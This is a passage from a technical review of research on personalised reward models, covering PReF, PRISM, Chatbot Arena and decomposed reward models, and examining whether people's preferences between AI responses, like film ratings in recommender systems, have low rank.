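This comes closer to a test of the low-rank assumption, because nobody constructed the missing reward model from the others. Adapting helped, so the missing model's preferences must overlap with the subspace that the others span. But four of the eight models used on UltraFeedback came from two developers, so the training group may have included a model closely related to the missing one. Beating the baselines also doesn't show how much of the missing model's reward lay outside the subspace.

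Each of these reward models reflects the average opinion of many people. Barreto and colleagues conjecture that their method would have a larger advantage with individual people, because averaging smooths out differences in taste. Studies with real annotators have provided little support for this so far, but individuals also make noisier choices than the reward models and supply far less data.

### How PReF finds its reward basis

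Shenfeld and colleagues start from a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses, in which 1 means that the user chose the first response and 0 the second. PReF fits *J* shared functions to this table in three steps:

1. A singular value decomposition finds the *J* strongest dimensions of the table. It gives each user *J* provisional weights and each pair *J* provisional scores.
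2. A neural network learns to predict a pair's scores from the text, so that the model can score responses it hasn't seen.
3. The network and the user weights then change together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model, with a penalty on large weights.

The first step matters because the reward multiplies two unknowns, the weights and the scores, so a search from a random starting point can get stuck in many different places. In the researchers' tests, results varied much more between runs when the decomposition was skipped. The penalty is needed because doubling all the scores and halving all the weights would leave every reward unchanged.

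PReF chooses each question for a new user to reduce the greatest remaining uncertainty about that user's weights. Fifteen questions chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 chosen at random.

The researchers first tested PReF on Attributes, a simulated dataset built from seven contrasts, such as verbose or concise, formal or informal, and humorous or serious. Each user has two traits from different contrasts, which gives 84 combinations. GPT-4o played every user and judged the same 100 pairs each time, so the table has no gaps. If opposite traits have exactly opposite effects, users can disagree along seven dimensions, and an eighth covers whatever GPT-4o prefers regardless of its role. PReF used eight functions on this dataset. When GPT-4 labelled the main dimensions of the fitted model, some labels, including "Informal vs. Formal", closely resembled the original contrasts.

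### The elbow at six dimensions

The PRISM experiment is more informative because the researchers didn't choose the contrasts. They took the profiles of 1,500 PRISM participants, which include age, religion, values in the participant's own words and ratings of how much they care about qualities such as creativity and factuality. They selected 2,262 prompts likely to cause disagreement. For each prompt, they took a response from PRISM and had a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, revise it to suit a randomly chosen participant. GPT-4o then compared the original and revised responses in the role of each of 50 participants. It saw the responses in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first or second. This produced about 110,000 judgements, which filled 3% of the table.

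With 40 answers from each new user, accuracy improved as the researchers added functions, but the gains diminished beyond six. The singular values of the training table also had an elbow at about six. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that researchers could use these values to choose the number of functions without training a model for each candidate number.

The blanks in the table probably didn't cause such an early elbow. With a fifth of the users and a fifth of the pairs set aside, the training table had about 1,200 rows and 1,800 columns. If the blanks count as neutral answers, the earlier threshold formula implies that a dimension must shift choices by about 7 percentage points to stand out. In principle, the table could fit about 50 dimensions of that strength. The elbow therefore suggests that a few dimensions of GPT-4o's role-playing were much stronger than the others.

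Weaker but useful dimensions may lie beyond the elbow at six dimensions, as with any elbow, and 40 answers may be too few to estimate more weights. The method factorises the table without first subtracting the average choice on each pair, so at least one of the six dimensions probably represents what all the simulated users had in common. That would leave about five dimensions of disagreement. The accuracy curve and the spectrum come from the same judgements, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

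More importantly, GPT-4o can distinguish users only by their profiles. If two people with similar backgrounds and stated values enjoy different kinds of joke, the simulation will give them the same taste. The revised responses have a similar limitation, since they differ from the originals in ways that Qwen associated with a profile. Shenfeld and colleagues cite earlier work in which the judgements of such role-playing models correlated highly with people's. However, a model could achieve a high correlation by predicting widely shared preferences, even if it got people's disagreements wrong.

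PReF's performance also depended on who made the choices. On both simulated datasets, it beat the single-reward model by 10–15% in area under the ROC curve (where guessing scores 50%) when new users had given fewer than ten answers. When Rezk and colleagues trained a modified version of PReF on the choices PRISM participants actually made, it was 1.8 points less accurate than their single-reward model. The two studies differ in many ways, but the participants simulated by GPT-4o were evidently much easier to personalise for than the real ones.

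### A trial with 28 volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 human volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering. Each volunteer compared two responses to each of 30 prompts. PReF learned the volunteer's weights from the first 15 choices. In the other 15, one response was GPT-4o's ordinary answer and the other was a personalised revision. To produce the revision, GPT-4o rewrote its answer many times, each time using a random pair of traits, and PReF selected the version that scored highest under the volunteer's weights.

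The personalised responses won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%. This interval is about twice as wide as it would be if everyone had the same underlying win rate, which suggests that some volunteers benefited much more than others. Indeed, some preferred the personalised response almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. The researchers suggest that their small set of traits may not have included any that the indifferent volunteers cared about.

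The trial is evidence that a basis learned from simulated users can be useful to real ones, but it doesn't show whether people's preferences have rank six. The volunteers' weights applied to the eight functions from Attributes, not the six from the PRISM experiment, and the researchers didn't try different numbers of functions. A claim about rank also has to account for all of a person's tastes, and a basis can win a comparison with the ordinary answer by capturing only one. For example, someone who likes concise answers may prefer a more concise one even if they have 50 other tastes that PReF ignores.

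Even the benefit of personalisation is uncertain, because the trial had no control group that received revisions chosen with someone else's weights. If most volunteers liked shorter or more confident answers than GPT-4o usually writes, revisions chosen with a single set of weights for everyone could have won many of the same comparisons.

### Whether language models vary in fewer ways than people

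If language models vary in fewer ways than people, a spectrum computed from simulated users will make human preferences look simpler than they are. The closest comparison so far concerns judgements about property. In *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 42 scenarios in which two to four parties have a claim to something, such as a rabbit that one person wove from grass another person gave them. The researchers asked 108 people in China and 24 language models to divide 100 points among the claimants. In a principal component analysis of each group's answers, the first 18 components accounted for 80% of the variance among people, while the models needed only 14.

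In both tables, the columns are the points given to each claimant. Because the points in a scenario must add up to 100, there are 55 independent columns. Each row of the human table is one person. The model table has 120 rows, with five repeated answers from each of the 24 models. None of these models was playing a person, so the comparison measures how the models' default answers differ, not how much one model's answers would vary if it played 108 different people.

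The difference between 18 components for people and 14 for models is also hard to interpret. With only 24 models, stable differences between them can span at most 23 dimensions, and random variation between repeated answers adds more. The people answered only once, so their 18 components include noise as well as stable opinions. As a rough guide, random answers from 108 people, with equal variance in all 55 columns, would need about 28 components to reach 80% of the variance. The human answers are more structured than that, but their first three components account for only 28.9% of the variance, so a few dimensions are far from enough to describe them.

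The models differed more clearly from people in how much their answers varied. Their variance along the 18 main human components was 32.6% of people's, and it was smaller on every component. Lower variance doesn't reduce the exact rank, but it can reduce the apparent rank by making weak dimensions hard to distinguish from noise.

Zollo and colleagues compared role-playing with their own simulated users, not with people. They used a reward model to score responses as 500 written personas. For close to 90% of prompts, more than half of the personas chose the same response out of eight. With users mixed from ten reward models, that happened for only about half. At least five different responses received at least one vote on roughly 30% of prompts with personas and 60% with mixed users. These figures also measure the amount of disagreement, not its dimensions, but they suggest that adding a persona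 to a prompt changes a model's judgements less than switching to another model does.

Language models may also differ from one another along different dimensions than people do. For *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 psychological questionnaires to 50 language models. One component accounted for 47.1% of the variance between models, and five accounted for 74.0%. The researchers reduced each questionnaire to a single score before the analysis, which removed any further dimensions within it. They also had no matching human sample, so for both reasons the results can't be compared with the 18 human components in the ownership study.

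The main component ran from models that were readier to claim feelings and bodily sensations to models that gave more socially desirable answers. Plisiecki and colleagues think this contrast would be unusual among people and may come from the way developers train models. They also cite earlier work in which language models' questionnaire responses didn't reproduce the structure found in people's answers. If the same is true of preferences between responses, a reward basis learned from simulated users could have the right number of functions and still span the wrong subspace.

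None of these studies compares role-playing models with the particular people they represent. The ownership scenarios would suit such a test because every participant answered every question. Researchers could collect a profile from each person, have one language model answer all 42 scenarios in that person's place, and compare the spectra of the real and simulated answer tables, which would have the same rows and columns. They could also check whether the main dimensions of the simulated table predict how the real people disagreed.

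## Dimensions found in response features and in stated reasons

Researchers can also get around the shortage of repeated judgements by taking choices that real people have already made and looking for dimensions in the responses, or in the reasons for choosing them. They have reported 21 categories of preference, 100 useful components and ten named dimensions. These numbers are not estimates of rank, because none of them comes from a table with a row for each rater.

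### Twenty-one categories of reasons

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) tried to work out why visitors voted as they did. They started with a release of 33,000 conversations and kept the 18,319 that were in English, had a clear winner and consisted of one question and its answers. They showed GPT-4o the question, both answers and the visitor's choice, and asked it for the most likely stylistic reasons for that choice.

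GPT-4o generated 4,469 distinct preferences, each phrased as wanting more of something. It then merged similar ones into 230 categories, and the researchers kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of the data. Clarity applied to 48% of choices, thoroughness to 39%, accuracy to 29% and conciseness to 15%. The rarest of the 21, efficiency, applied to 1.1%. The percentages total more than 100 because most choices had two reasons.

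The paper's main result is that these 21 categories cover over 89%, but Vodrahalli and colleagues are inconsistent about what this is a percentage of. In the abstract it is "preference variation across individuals", elsewhere it is the 4,469 preferences, and in a diagram it is the dataset. It is most likely the data, because the counts in their tables put 2,752 of the 4,469 preferences, or 62%, in the 21 categories.

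None of these shares measures how people differ. Suppose everyone has the same reward function, which weights accuracy, clarity and conciseness equally. One pair of responses differs only in accuracy, another only in clarity, and a third only in conciseness. GPT-4o would list a different reason for the choice in each pair, and three categories would cover all the reasons, even though the raters agree completely and their disagreement has rank zero.

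The number of categories also does not match the number of dimensions. "Engagement" contains 237 of GPT-4o's original preferences, from humour to effective openings, while thoroughness and conciseness may be opposite ends of one dimension. The 1% cut-off removes rare tastes, including any that matter greatly to a few people.

Vodrahalli and colleagues compare their categories to the Big Five personality traits and to eigenfaces, a small set of images that can be mixed to approximate most faces. Psychologists found the Big Five by studying which traits vary together across people, and eigenfaces are computed from how pixels vary together across faces. The Arena analysis groups reasons but does not measure which ones occur together in the same person.

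The data would have allowed a first attempt at that question because, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023), every vote has an anonymised user ID. But the 33,000 conversations came from more than 13,000 users, about 2.5 each, and the users wrote their own questions. An analyst would therefore face the same lack of overlap as in PRISM, with even less data on each person.

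### Whether the reasons are the real ones

To check GPT-4o's reasons, Vodrahalli and colleagues showed 50 people 20 pairs of responses each and told them which response in each pair most people preferred. Participants could tick any of six explanations: a specific reason GPT-4o had given for that pair, four reasons from progressively less related parts of the data, and "other reason(s)". They ticked GPT-4o's reason over 70% of the time and "other" 8.35% of the time. The researchers conclude that the 21 categories cover more than 90% of real human preferences.

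That conclusion is too strong, because participants saw five short phrases, not the 21 categories, and one of the phrases had been written for the specific pair they were shown. They were also explaining a stranger's choice. The result shows that other people find GPT-4o's explanations plausible, but those people may share the explanations' underlying assumptions about why anyone would prefer an answer.

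The raters' own explanations are better evidence. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a subset of Community Alignment in which raters had explained their choices in writing. The researchers had already trained a sparse autoencoder on the dataset. This network describes the difference between two responses using a few features from a longer list, here about four out of 32. A language model then named the features from examples.

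In 5,000 random pairs, a language model judged that 60.4% of the raters' explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. The features therefore capture some of what raters thought they were doing. But the explanations and feature descriptions are short and general, so they can easily match even when a feature doesn't apply to the pair.

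Different names can also refer to nearly the same thing. Eldagla and colleagues had a language model write pairs of responses that differed in one named concept, and used the average difference in features as that concept's direction. The directions for eleven concepts had an effective rank of only 3.5, computed from the entropy of the singular values. Five concepts related to quality had an effective rank of 1.5, and the directions for safety and values were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.98.

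The directions also depended on which language model wrote the examples. When two models received identical prompts for six concepts, the average cosine similarity between their directions was 0.67. For repetition it was −0.25, meaning the two directions were slightly opposed. Counting named concepts is therefore a poor way to estimate the number of dimensions, even without considering how raters differ.

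### Principal components of response differences

Decomposed reward models look for dimensions in response features before naming them. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*. They took about 550,000 comparisons, some judged by people and some by GPT models, and passed both responses through a fixed network. For each comparison, they subtracted the rejected response's features from the chosen response's. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these differences vary most.

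This gives as many components as there are features, 2,048 for the smaller network and 4,096 for the larger. Each component serves as a reward function. To adapt to a new user, Luo and colleagues measure how well each component alone predicts a few of the user's choices and give better predictors more weight. The weights are positive and add up to one. The main experiments use the 100 components with the most variance and 5 or 15 examples per user.

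| Network and benchmark | Single-reward model | 100 random directions | 100 principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, RPR (5 examples) | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| Gemma 2B, RewardBench (15 examples) | 73.3% | 78.7% | 81.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, RPR (5 examples) | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, RewardBench (15 examples) | 87.1% | 86.8% | 88.5% |

The third column shows results for the better of two ways of drawing random directions. With Gemma, random directions provide about 70% of the improvement over the single-reward model, probably because they can adapt to the examples, unlike the single-reward model. The principal components are a better starting point, scoring 1.7 to 5.6 points higher than random directions across the four rows.

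However, each "new user" in RPR is a criterion, such as humour or scientific rigour, rather than a person, and every example rewards that criterion. In RewardBench, each is a kind of task, such as safety or reasoning. The results show that the features contain enough information to recognise humour after five examples, but not how many criteria it would take to describe a population, or whether real people's tastes resemble these ones.

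The components don't describe tastes either. They come from the covariance of feature differences, which describes the responses. The analysis averages *zz*ᵀ, where *z* is the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's, and *zz*ᵀ is the table of products between every pair of entries in *z*. Reversing a choice changes *z* to −*z* but leaves the products the same, so every rater could reverse every choice without changing the components. If the analyst first subtracts the average difference, the choices affect the result, but only through the average that was subtracted.

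Luo and colleagues offer a derivation that seems to connect the components to preferences. They start from the usual Bradley–Terry objective with a penalty λ on large weights, and simplify it for small reward gaps. Carried through, the simplification gives the best weight vector as

*w* = ½ (¼Σ + 2λ*I*)⁻¹ *m*

where Σ is the average of *zz*ᵀ, *I* is the identity matrix and *m* is the average of *z*. All the information about what people chose is in *m*. The derivation assumes that *m* is zero, which leaves *w* = 0 as the only solution. It arrives at principal components instead because it leaves the sign of one constant open, and that constant is in fact negative. The method may still work well, as the table suggests, but the derivation gives no reason to expect people's preferences to line up with the components.

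Luo and colleagues also found that accuracy stopped improving beyond about 100 components, and that fewer components could work better when there were only three examples. They suggest that the most meaningful directions lie within the first 100. The figure of 100 depends on the network, the benchmarks and the number of examples, and the experiment doesn't measure how people disagree.

### Named dimensions and the variation they miss

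Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, combine the two approaches by finding reasons first and then locating them in the features. They applied the method to moral dilemmas, films, wines and language models' responses. For each domain:

1. A language model reads 100 pairs of options and suggests five reasons for choosing each side.
2. It groups the reasons into themes, then condenses the themes into a set number of named dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films.
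3. It judges which of two options has more of each quality, and a Bradley–Terry model turns these judgements into scores.
4. A regression finds the direction in a 4,096-dimensional text embedding that best predicts each score.

The researchers then calculated how much of the variation between options these directions together capture. They compared this share with that captured by the same number of leading principal components, which is the most any basis of that size could capture. The last column below follows from the ratios they report.

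| Domain | Options | Named dimensions | Variation captured | Most possible with that many dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 300 | 10 | 15.1% | 26% |
| Films | 100 | 10 | 14.6% | 31% |
| Wines | 100 | 15 | 17.2% | 32% |
| Language-model responses | 50 | 15 | 6.2% | 43% |

In all four domains the spectrum decayed slowly, with no sharp elbow. Even the best 10 or 15 dimensions captured less than half of the variation. If anything, the small size of the collections makes the variation look more concentrated than it is. Fifty responses can differ along at most 49 directions, so 15 dimensions would capture 31% of the variation even if it were spread evenly across all 49.

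The named dimensions did worst on language models' responses, where they also overlapped most. On average, the other 14 dimensions accounted for 46% of the variation in each dimension, compared with 10–17% in the other domains. The figure for practicality was 62%. Some of the variation that the named dimensions missed is probably irrelevant to anyone's preferences, because Wojtowicz and colleagues compared options drawn at random from each collection, and these can differ in subject as well as in quality.

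These spectra aren't evidence against the low-rank assumption because, like Luo and colleagues' components, they don't measure differences between raters. The researchers told the language model how many named dimensions to produce, so that number isn't a finding about people either. PReF's elbow at six dimensions did come from a table with a row for each user, but GPT-4o simulated the users.

### Predicting choices from ten dimensions

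Wojtowicz and colleagues collected choices from people in two pre-registered experiments, one on moral dilemmas with 450 participants and one on films with 449. Each participant made 20 choices, such as which of two films they would rather watch right now. The researchers fitted a separate set of ten weights to each participant and tested the weights by leaving out one choice at a time.

About a third of the participants in each experiment only made choices. For them, the researchers compared the ten named dimensions with ten random directions. The others also saw statements of what the model had inferred, such as "You value Tradition Adherence", and could correct them. For these participants, the researchers compared the named dimensions with and without the corrections.

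| Comparison | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions against random directions | +8.1 points (153 people) | +6.8 points (152 people) |
| Confirming or removing inferences against choices alone | +4.5 points (146 people) | −0.7 points (151 people) |
| Rating each inference on five levels against choices alone | +2.3 points (151 people) | +2.6 points (146 people) |

All the gains in the table are statistically significant, and the small loss is not. The researchers tuned the models' settings for each group of participants on the other groups. With the settings used during the experiments, the gains over random directions were 7.3 and 4.6 points, and the gains from corrections were smaller, at most 1.8 points. On a six-point scale, participants also rated predictions from the named dimensions as more accurate than those from random directions, by 1.5 points for dilemmas and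 2.2 for films.

The named dimensions are clearly useful, but random directions are a weak baseline. Ten random directions out of 4,096 capture about 0.24% of the variation between options on average, while the named dimensions capture about 15%. A model restricted to random directions has little information about how two films differ, so it is unlikely to learn what anyone likes.

Principal components are a better comparison than random directions because, like the named dimensions, they capture a lot of variation, but they are chosen without regard to what might matter to people. The named dimensions predicted choices better than ten principal components for moral dilemmas and about equally well for films. For films, the advantage over random directions may therefore come entirely from using directions along which the options vary a lot. The researchers didn't report a model that used all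 4,096 features with a penalty on large weights, so we can't tell how much the restriction to ten dimensions helped or hurt.

They also didn't compare the individual models with a single model for everyone. If all 450 participants had the same moral views, ten well-chosen dimensions would still help each model learn those views from one person's 20 choices. The gains therefore don't depend on people differing, let alone on their differing along ten dimensions or fewer.

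According to Wojtowicz and colleagues, most participants' fitted weights are concentrated on a few of the ten dimensions. This does not imply that the reward matrix has low rank. If 500 people each cared about only one of 500 dimensions, and no two cared about the same one, each person's preferences would be as simple as possible, but the matrix would have rank 500.

The experiments could still give some evidence on rank, because the researchers have released the participants' choices. An analyst could put the fitted weights in a table with a row for each person, subtract the average and compute the spectrum. Each person's ten weights would be estimated from 20 noisy choices, so much of the apparent disagreement would be estimation error, and the measured rank couldn't exceed ten. But the spectrum might show whether people's disagreements about films or dilemmas are concentrated on two or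 three combinations of the named dimensions.

### Many differences, few that matter

Ten dimensions can miss 85% of the variation and still predict choices, because people can ignore most of the ways in which options differ. Suppose responses vary equally along 100 unrelated directions, but everyone cares about only two of them, length and warmth. People's preferences then have rank at most two, and a basis made of those two directions predicts choices as well as all 100 would, although it captures only 2% of the variation. If people's tastes instead span all 100 directions, their preferences have rank 100, and the same basis predicts badly while still capturing 2% of the variation.

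Movva and colleagues similarly distinguish measurable preferences, the ways responses in a dataset differ, from expressed preferences, the differences that predict people's choices. Measurable preferences depend heavily on how researchers produce the responses. Raters in PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question, while Community Alignment's differed more in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options.

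Movva and colleagues studied expressed preferences by using their 32 features to predict choices in seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. The average area under the ROC curve was 0.672 for the features, compared with 0.766 for a fine-tuned reward model and 0.5 for guessing. The features therefore gave about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing, even though only about four were active for each pair of responses.

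So a few features can predict much of what people choose. But this model uses the same weights for everyone in a dataset, so its rank is one no matter how many features it uses.

The weights did differ between datasets. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to win on Reddit and Chatbot Arena and less likely to win in HH-RLHF, a dataset collected by Anthropic. More generally, the preferences of Reddit and Arena users tended to be opposite to those of raters in HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment. This pattern looks like a single axis of disagreement, though five datasets can differ along at most four independent axes. The instructions, questions and responses also differed between datasets, so the same people might have made different choices in each one.

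### Features that divide raters

Movva and colleagues also used the rater IDs in Community Alignment to estimate how much raters differ on each feature. For each feature, they fitted a model that gives every rater their own weight, then estimated the spread of those weights. The most divisive feature was whether a response used paragraphs or bulleted lists, with a standard deviation of 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the next feature. Most raters disliked paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred them.

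Suppose a rater's weight on a feature is one standard deviation above average, and two responses differ in that feature by a typical amount. When the choice is close to even, the higher weight changes the chance of choosing a response by about 10 percentage points for paragraphs and 5 for the runner-up. By the earlier calculation, knowing a 10-point shift exactly would raise accuracy by only about 2 points. The researchers found a gain of roughly that size when they personalised only the paragraph weight. After 16 conversations with a rater, the area under the curve had risen by up to 1.1%.

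This small but significant gain is compatible with the finding by Eldagla and colleagues that personal weights gave no benefit on the same dataset. Eldagla and colleagues learned general directions from a reward model's features, whereas Movva and colleagues adjusted one weight on a feature they already knew to be divisive. A single weak taste is much easier to estimate when the relevant feature doesn't have to be learned as well.

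Counting the dimensions among the 32 features requires the 496 covariances between raters' weights on different features, as well as the spread of each weight. Movva and colleagues estimated each weight's spread separately, so their results can't show whether two features reflect the same preference. For example, the second most divisive feature was whether a response to a request for drafted text used prose or an outline, which may just reflect the taste for paragraphs again.

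## What recommender systems show about low-rank preferences

Research on language models lacks large tables in which many people judge the same items, but recommender systems have had them for twenty years. Their designers usually assume that a limited number of shared factors explain people's different tastes in films, songs or products. Early models typically used 20 to 100 factors, but some later ones have worked best with thousands.

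### Matrix factorisation and the Netflix Prize

*Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) describes the method that became standard. The ratings form a table with a row for each person and a column for each film, and most cells are empty. Matrix factorisation gives each film a short list of numbers for how much it has of each of several qualities. It gives each person a matching list for how much they like those qualities. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives the personal part of the predicted rating.

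The rest of the prediction comes from averages. In one of their examples, the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than the average film, and Joe, a critical viewer, gives 0.3 less than the average person. That predicts 3.9 stars before accounting for Joe's tastes. If Joe's factors were (−0.5, 0.4) and the film's were (0.8, −0.5), the personal part would be −0.4 − 0.2 = −0.6, and the prediction would fall to 3.3. Fitting the model means finding the averages and factors that minimise the squared error on the known ratings, plus a penalty on large values.

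The film factors correspond to shared reward functions, and a person's factors to their user weights. The model handles each film's average rating separately, so its factors mainly describe disagreement among people. In LoRe or PReF, by contrast, the number of functions must be large enough to also represent the reward that everyone shares.

A competition did much to make the method popular. In 2006 Netflix released more than 100 million ratings of 17,000 films by about 500,000 customers, and offered $1 million to the first team to cut its own system's error by 10%. Koren and his colleagues won the 2007 progress prize with an improvement of 8.43%, and shared the 2008 prize with another team for 9.46%. Their entries combined more than 100 sets of predictions, most from some form of factorisation.

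The strongest factors were easy to interpret. One ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films to serious dramas with strong female leads, and the next from quirky independent films to mainstream ones. But adding more factors kept improving accuracy in every version of the model that Koren and colleagues tested, the largest of which had 1,500 factors.

### Learning from comparisons instead of ratings

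Collaborative ranking applies the same idea to comparisons. In *Individualized Rank Aggregation using Nuclear Norm Regularization*, Lu and Negahban (2014) assume that each person has a hidden score for every item and chooses between items according to the Bradley–Terry model. Their method fits a table of these scores to the choices, penalising the sum of the table's singular values to favour low-rank tables. They prove that the squared error shrinks in proportion to *rd* log *d* / *n*, where *r* is the rank, *d* is the average of the number of people and the number of items, and *n* is the total number of comparisons. A further term covers tables that are only nearly low-rank.

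Lu and Negahban's result implies that learning from comparisons takes about as much data as learning from ratings, apart from constant factors. They tested the result only on simulated tables of rank four, with 100 to 250 people and as many items.

Park, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Completion*, worked with real ratings. They prove that any method needs at least about *r*(1 + *items*/*people*) comparisons per person, again ignoring constants. For a table the size of Netflix's and a rank of ten, that is about ten. The guarantee for their own method requires this number times the squared logarithm of the number of people and films, a factor of about 170 here. LoRe descends from these methods but computes scores from the text instead of learning separate numbers for each item.

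To test a practical version of the method, they turned ratings into comparisons. If someone gave one film four stars and another three, the model learned only that the person preferred the first. They compared the method with a single ranking for everyone and measured accuracy by NDCG@10, which reaches its maximum of 1 when the top ten films in a person's predicted ranking are the ones that person rated highest, in the right order.

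| Dataset | Ratings per person | One ranking for everyone | Low-rank model, all comparisons | Low-rank model, as many comparisons as ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 20 | 0.750 | 0.731 | 0.700 |
| MovieLens 1M | 50 | 0.750 | 0.771 | 0.739 |
| MovieLens 1M | 100 | 0.748 | 0.790 | 0.751 |
| MovieLens 10M | 20 | 0.726 | 0.706 | 0.705 |
| MovieLens 10M | 50 | 0.718 | 0.751 | 0.721 |
| MovieLens 10M | 100 | 0.710 | 0.769 | 0.725 |
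| Netflix | 20 | 0.761 | 0.713 | 0.682 |
| Netflix | 50 | 0.764 | 0.764 | 0.711 |
| Netflix | 100 | 0.766 | 0.801 | 0.739 |

The single ranking did better than the personalised model on all three datasets with 20 ratings per person, but the personalised model did better on all three with 100. Twenty ratings were too few to show how people's tastes in films differ, so a researcher who saw only those results might wrongly conclude that everyone has the same taste. Too little data may also explain why a single-reward model did better than personalised ones in the experiments on PRISM, which has about 20 comparisons per person.

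Even the 20-rating rows have more data per person than is typical for language models, because 20 ratings imply up to 190 comparisons. The last column is closer to what language-model researchers have, because it uses only as many comparisons as there were ratings, chosen from the pairs with the largest rating gaps. On Netflix, 100 such comparisons per person still weren't enough to beat the single ranking, although that ranking probably used all the comparisons.

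The table contains little information about rank. The paper gives a rank for only one experiment, in which models predicted which films people had rated at all. Both models in that test had rank 100, and 22% of the low-rank model's top ten suggestions were correct, compared with 19% for a rival method.

### An elbow at rank ten

In *Local Low-Rank Matrix Approximation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2013) varied the rank and compared ordinary factorisation with LLORMA, a model that assumes the ratings table has low rank only locally. LLORMA picks 50 known ratings as anchors. For each anchor, it fits a separate low-rank table, giving more weight to ratings of similar films by similar people. It then predicts a rating by averaging the 50 tables, with more weight on those whose anchors are nearest. The table below gives the root-mean-square error in stars, so lower is better.

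| Rank | MovieLens 10M: ordinary | MovieLens 10M: local | Netflix: ordinary | Netflix: local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.872 | 0.865 | 0.939 | 0.930 |
| 5 | 0.826 | 0.805 | 0.884 | 0.860 |
| 10 | 0.822 | 0.789 | 0.877 | 0.844 |
| 20 | 0.822 | 0.782 | 0.874 | 0.834 |

Ordinary factorisation barely improved after rank ten in Lee and colleagues' experiments, but Koren and colleagues had already found improvements far beyond that rank on the Netflix data. The plateau is therefore poor evidence that tastes in films have about ten dimensions. The most likely explanation is that the penalty on large factors was too weak, which let additional factors fit noise. Lee and colleagues list a single small value for this penalty.

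Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019) add to this suspicion in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*. They carefully tuned an ordinary factorisation, and it beat the published results of every newly proposed method on MovieLens 10M. Some of LLORMA's advantage therefore probably came from being compared with a weak baseline.

If the rest is real, it suggests that a few dimensions describe tastes within each region, but that the dimensions differ between regions. Horror fans might differ in how much gore they like and fans of musicals in how much dancing they like, with no link between the two tastes. The combined table can then have a much higher rank than its parts. For example, combining 50 tables of rank five could give a rank of 250 or more. Preferences between language models' responses could have the same structure. A few dimensions might cover people's disagreements about code and another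 few their disagreements about poems, while a single reward basis for all prompts would need many more.

### Models with thousands of dimensions

Steck (2019), in *Embarrassingly Shallow Autoencoders for Sparse Data*, dropped the limit on rank. His model, EASE, has a weight for every ordered pair of items instead of factors, which comes to 1.7 billion weights for a catalogue of 41,140 songs. Each weight determines how much liking the first item raises or lowers the predicted score of the second. No item can help predict itself, because otherwise the model would just copy its input.

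The model can estimate so many weights because they depend only on how often items occur together in people's histories. Steck points out that more people can therefore make up for having few items per person. The same reasoning supports estimating covariances between pairs of responses from a couple of answers per rater. About 60% of the weights were negative, and setting these to zero reduced accuracy, so the model relied heavily on what people's choices implied they would not want.

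The table shows recall at 20, which is roughly the share of a person's held-out items that appear in the model's top 20.

| Model | MovieLens 20M | Netflix | Million Song |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular items for everyone | 0.162 | 0.116 | 0.043 |
| Factorisation, results available to Steck | 0.360 | 0.316 | 0.211 |
| EASE (full rank) | 0.391 | 0.362 | 0.333 |
| Factorisation, retuned in 2021 | 0.395 | — | 0.309 |

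The last row comes from *Revisiting the Performance of iALS on Item Recommendation Benchmarks* by Rendle, Zhang and colleagues (2021), who argue that factorisation had done badly because it was poorly tuned and often had too few dimensions. Their best models had 2,048 dimensions for films and 8,192 for songs, a fifth of the number of songs in the catalogue. Full rank is therefore unnecessary for films. EASE still did better on songs, and Rendle and colleagues suggest that the song data may have a very high rank.

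A penalty on the squared factors lets the model describe each person with 2,048 numbers, even though the average person in the film data supplied 73 ratings. In its simplest form, this penalty is equivalent to Lu and Negahban's penalty on the sum of singular values. It shrinks weak dimensions towards zero instead of cutting them off, so the model can use a little of each without fitting much noise. The best number of dimensions therefore doesn't measure the rank of people's tastes, and neither did the elbow at ten.

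The accuracy curves suggest a few strong dimensions followed by a long tail of weak ones. For films, 512 dimensions were enough to beat EASE, which scored at most about 2% below the best factorisation. Gains levelled off at around 1,024 dimensions for films and 8,192 for songs. Extra dimensions probably help somewhat less than these curves suggest, because the researchers tuned the settings for the largest models and used them for the smaller ones too.

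A neural network can also perform well with fewer dimensions. Mult-VAE, whose final layer is only 600 units wide, matched the retuned factorisation on films, at 0.395. On songs it scored 0.266, well below both factorisation and EASE.

More recent work has moved away from rank. *Alternatives to Shallow Autoencoders for Collaborative Filtering* (Mallea, Nebot and Mugica, 2026) beats EASE on standard benchmarks by using relationships between people as well as between items. This confirms that EASE had missed something about people's tastes, but what it missed need not be additional dimensions.

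### Who loses when the rank is too low

Low-rank models can have drawbacks that average accuracy doesn't measure. In *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems*, Ohsaka and Togashi (2023) trained factorisation models with 64 to 4,096 dimensions on the same film and song data. Models with few dimensions recommended popular items much more often. In some pairs of models with almost the same accuracy, the one with more dimensions recommended a far wider range of items.

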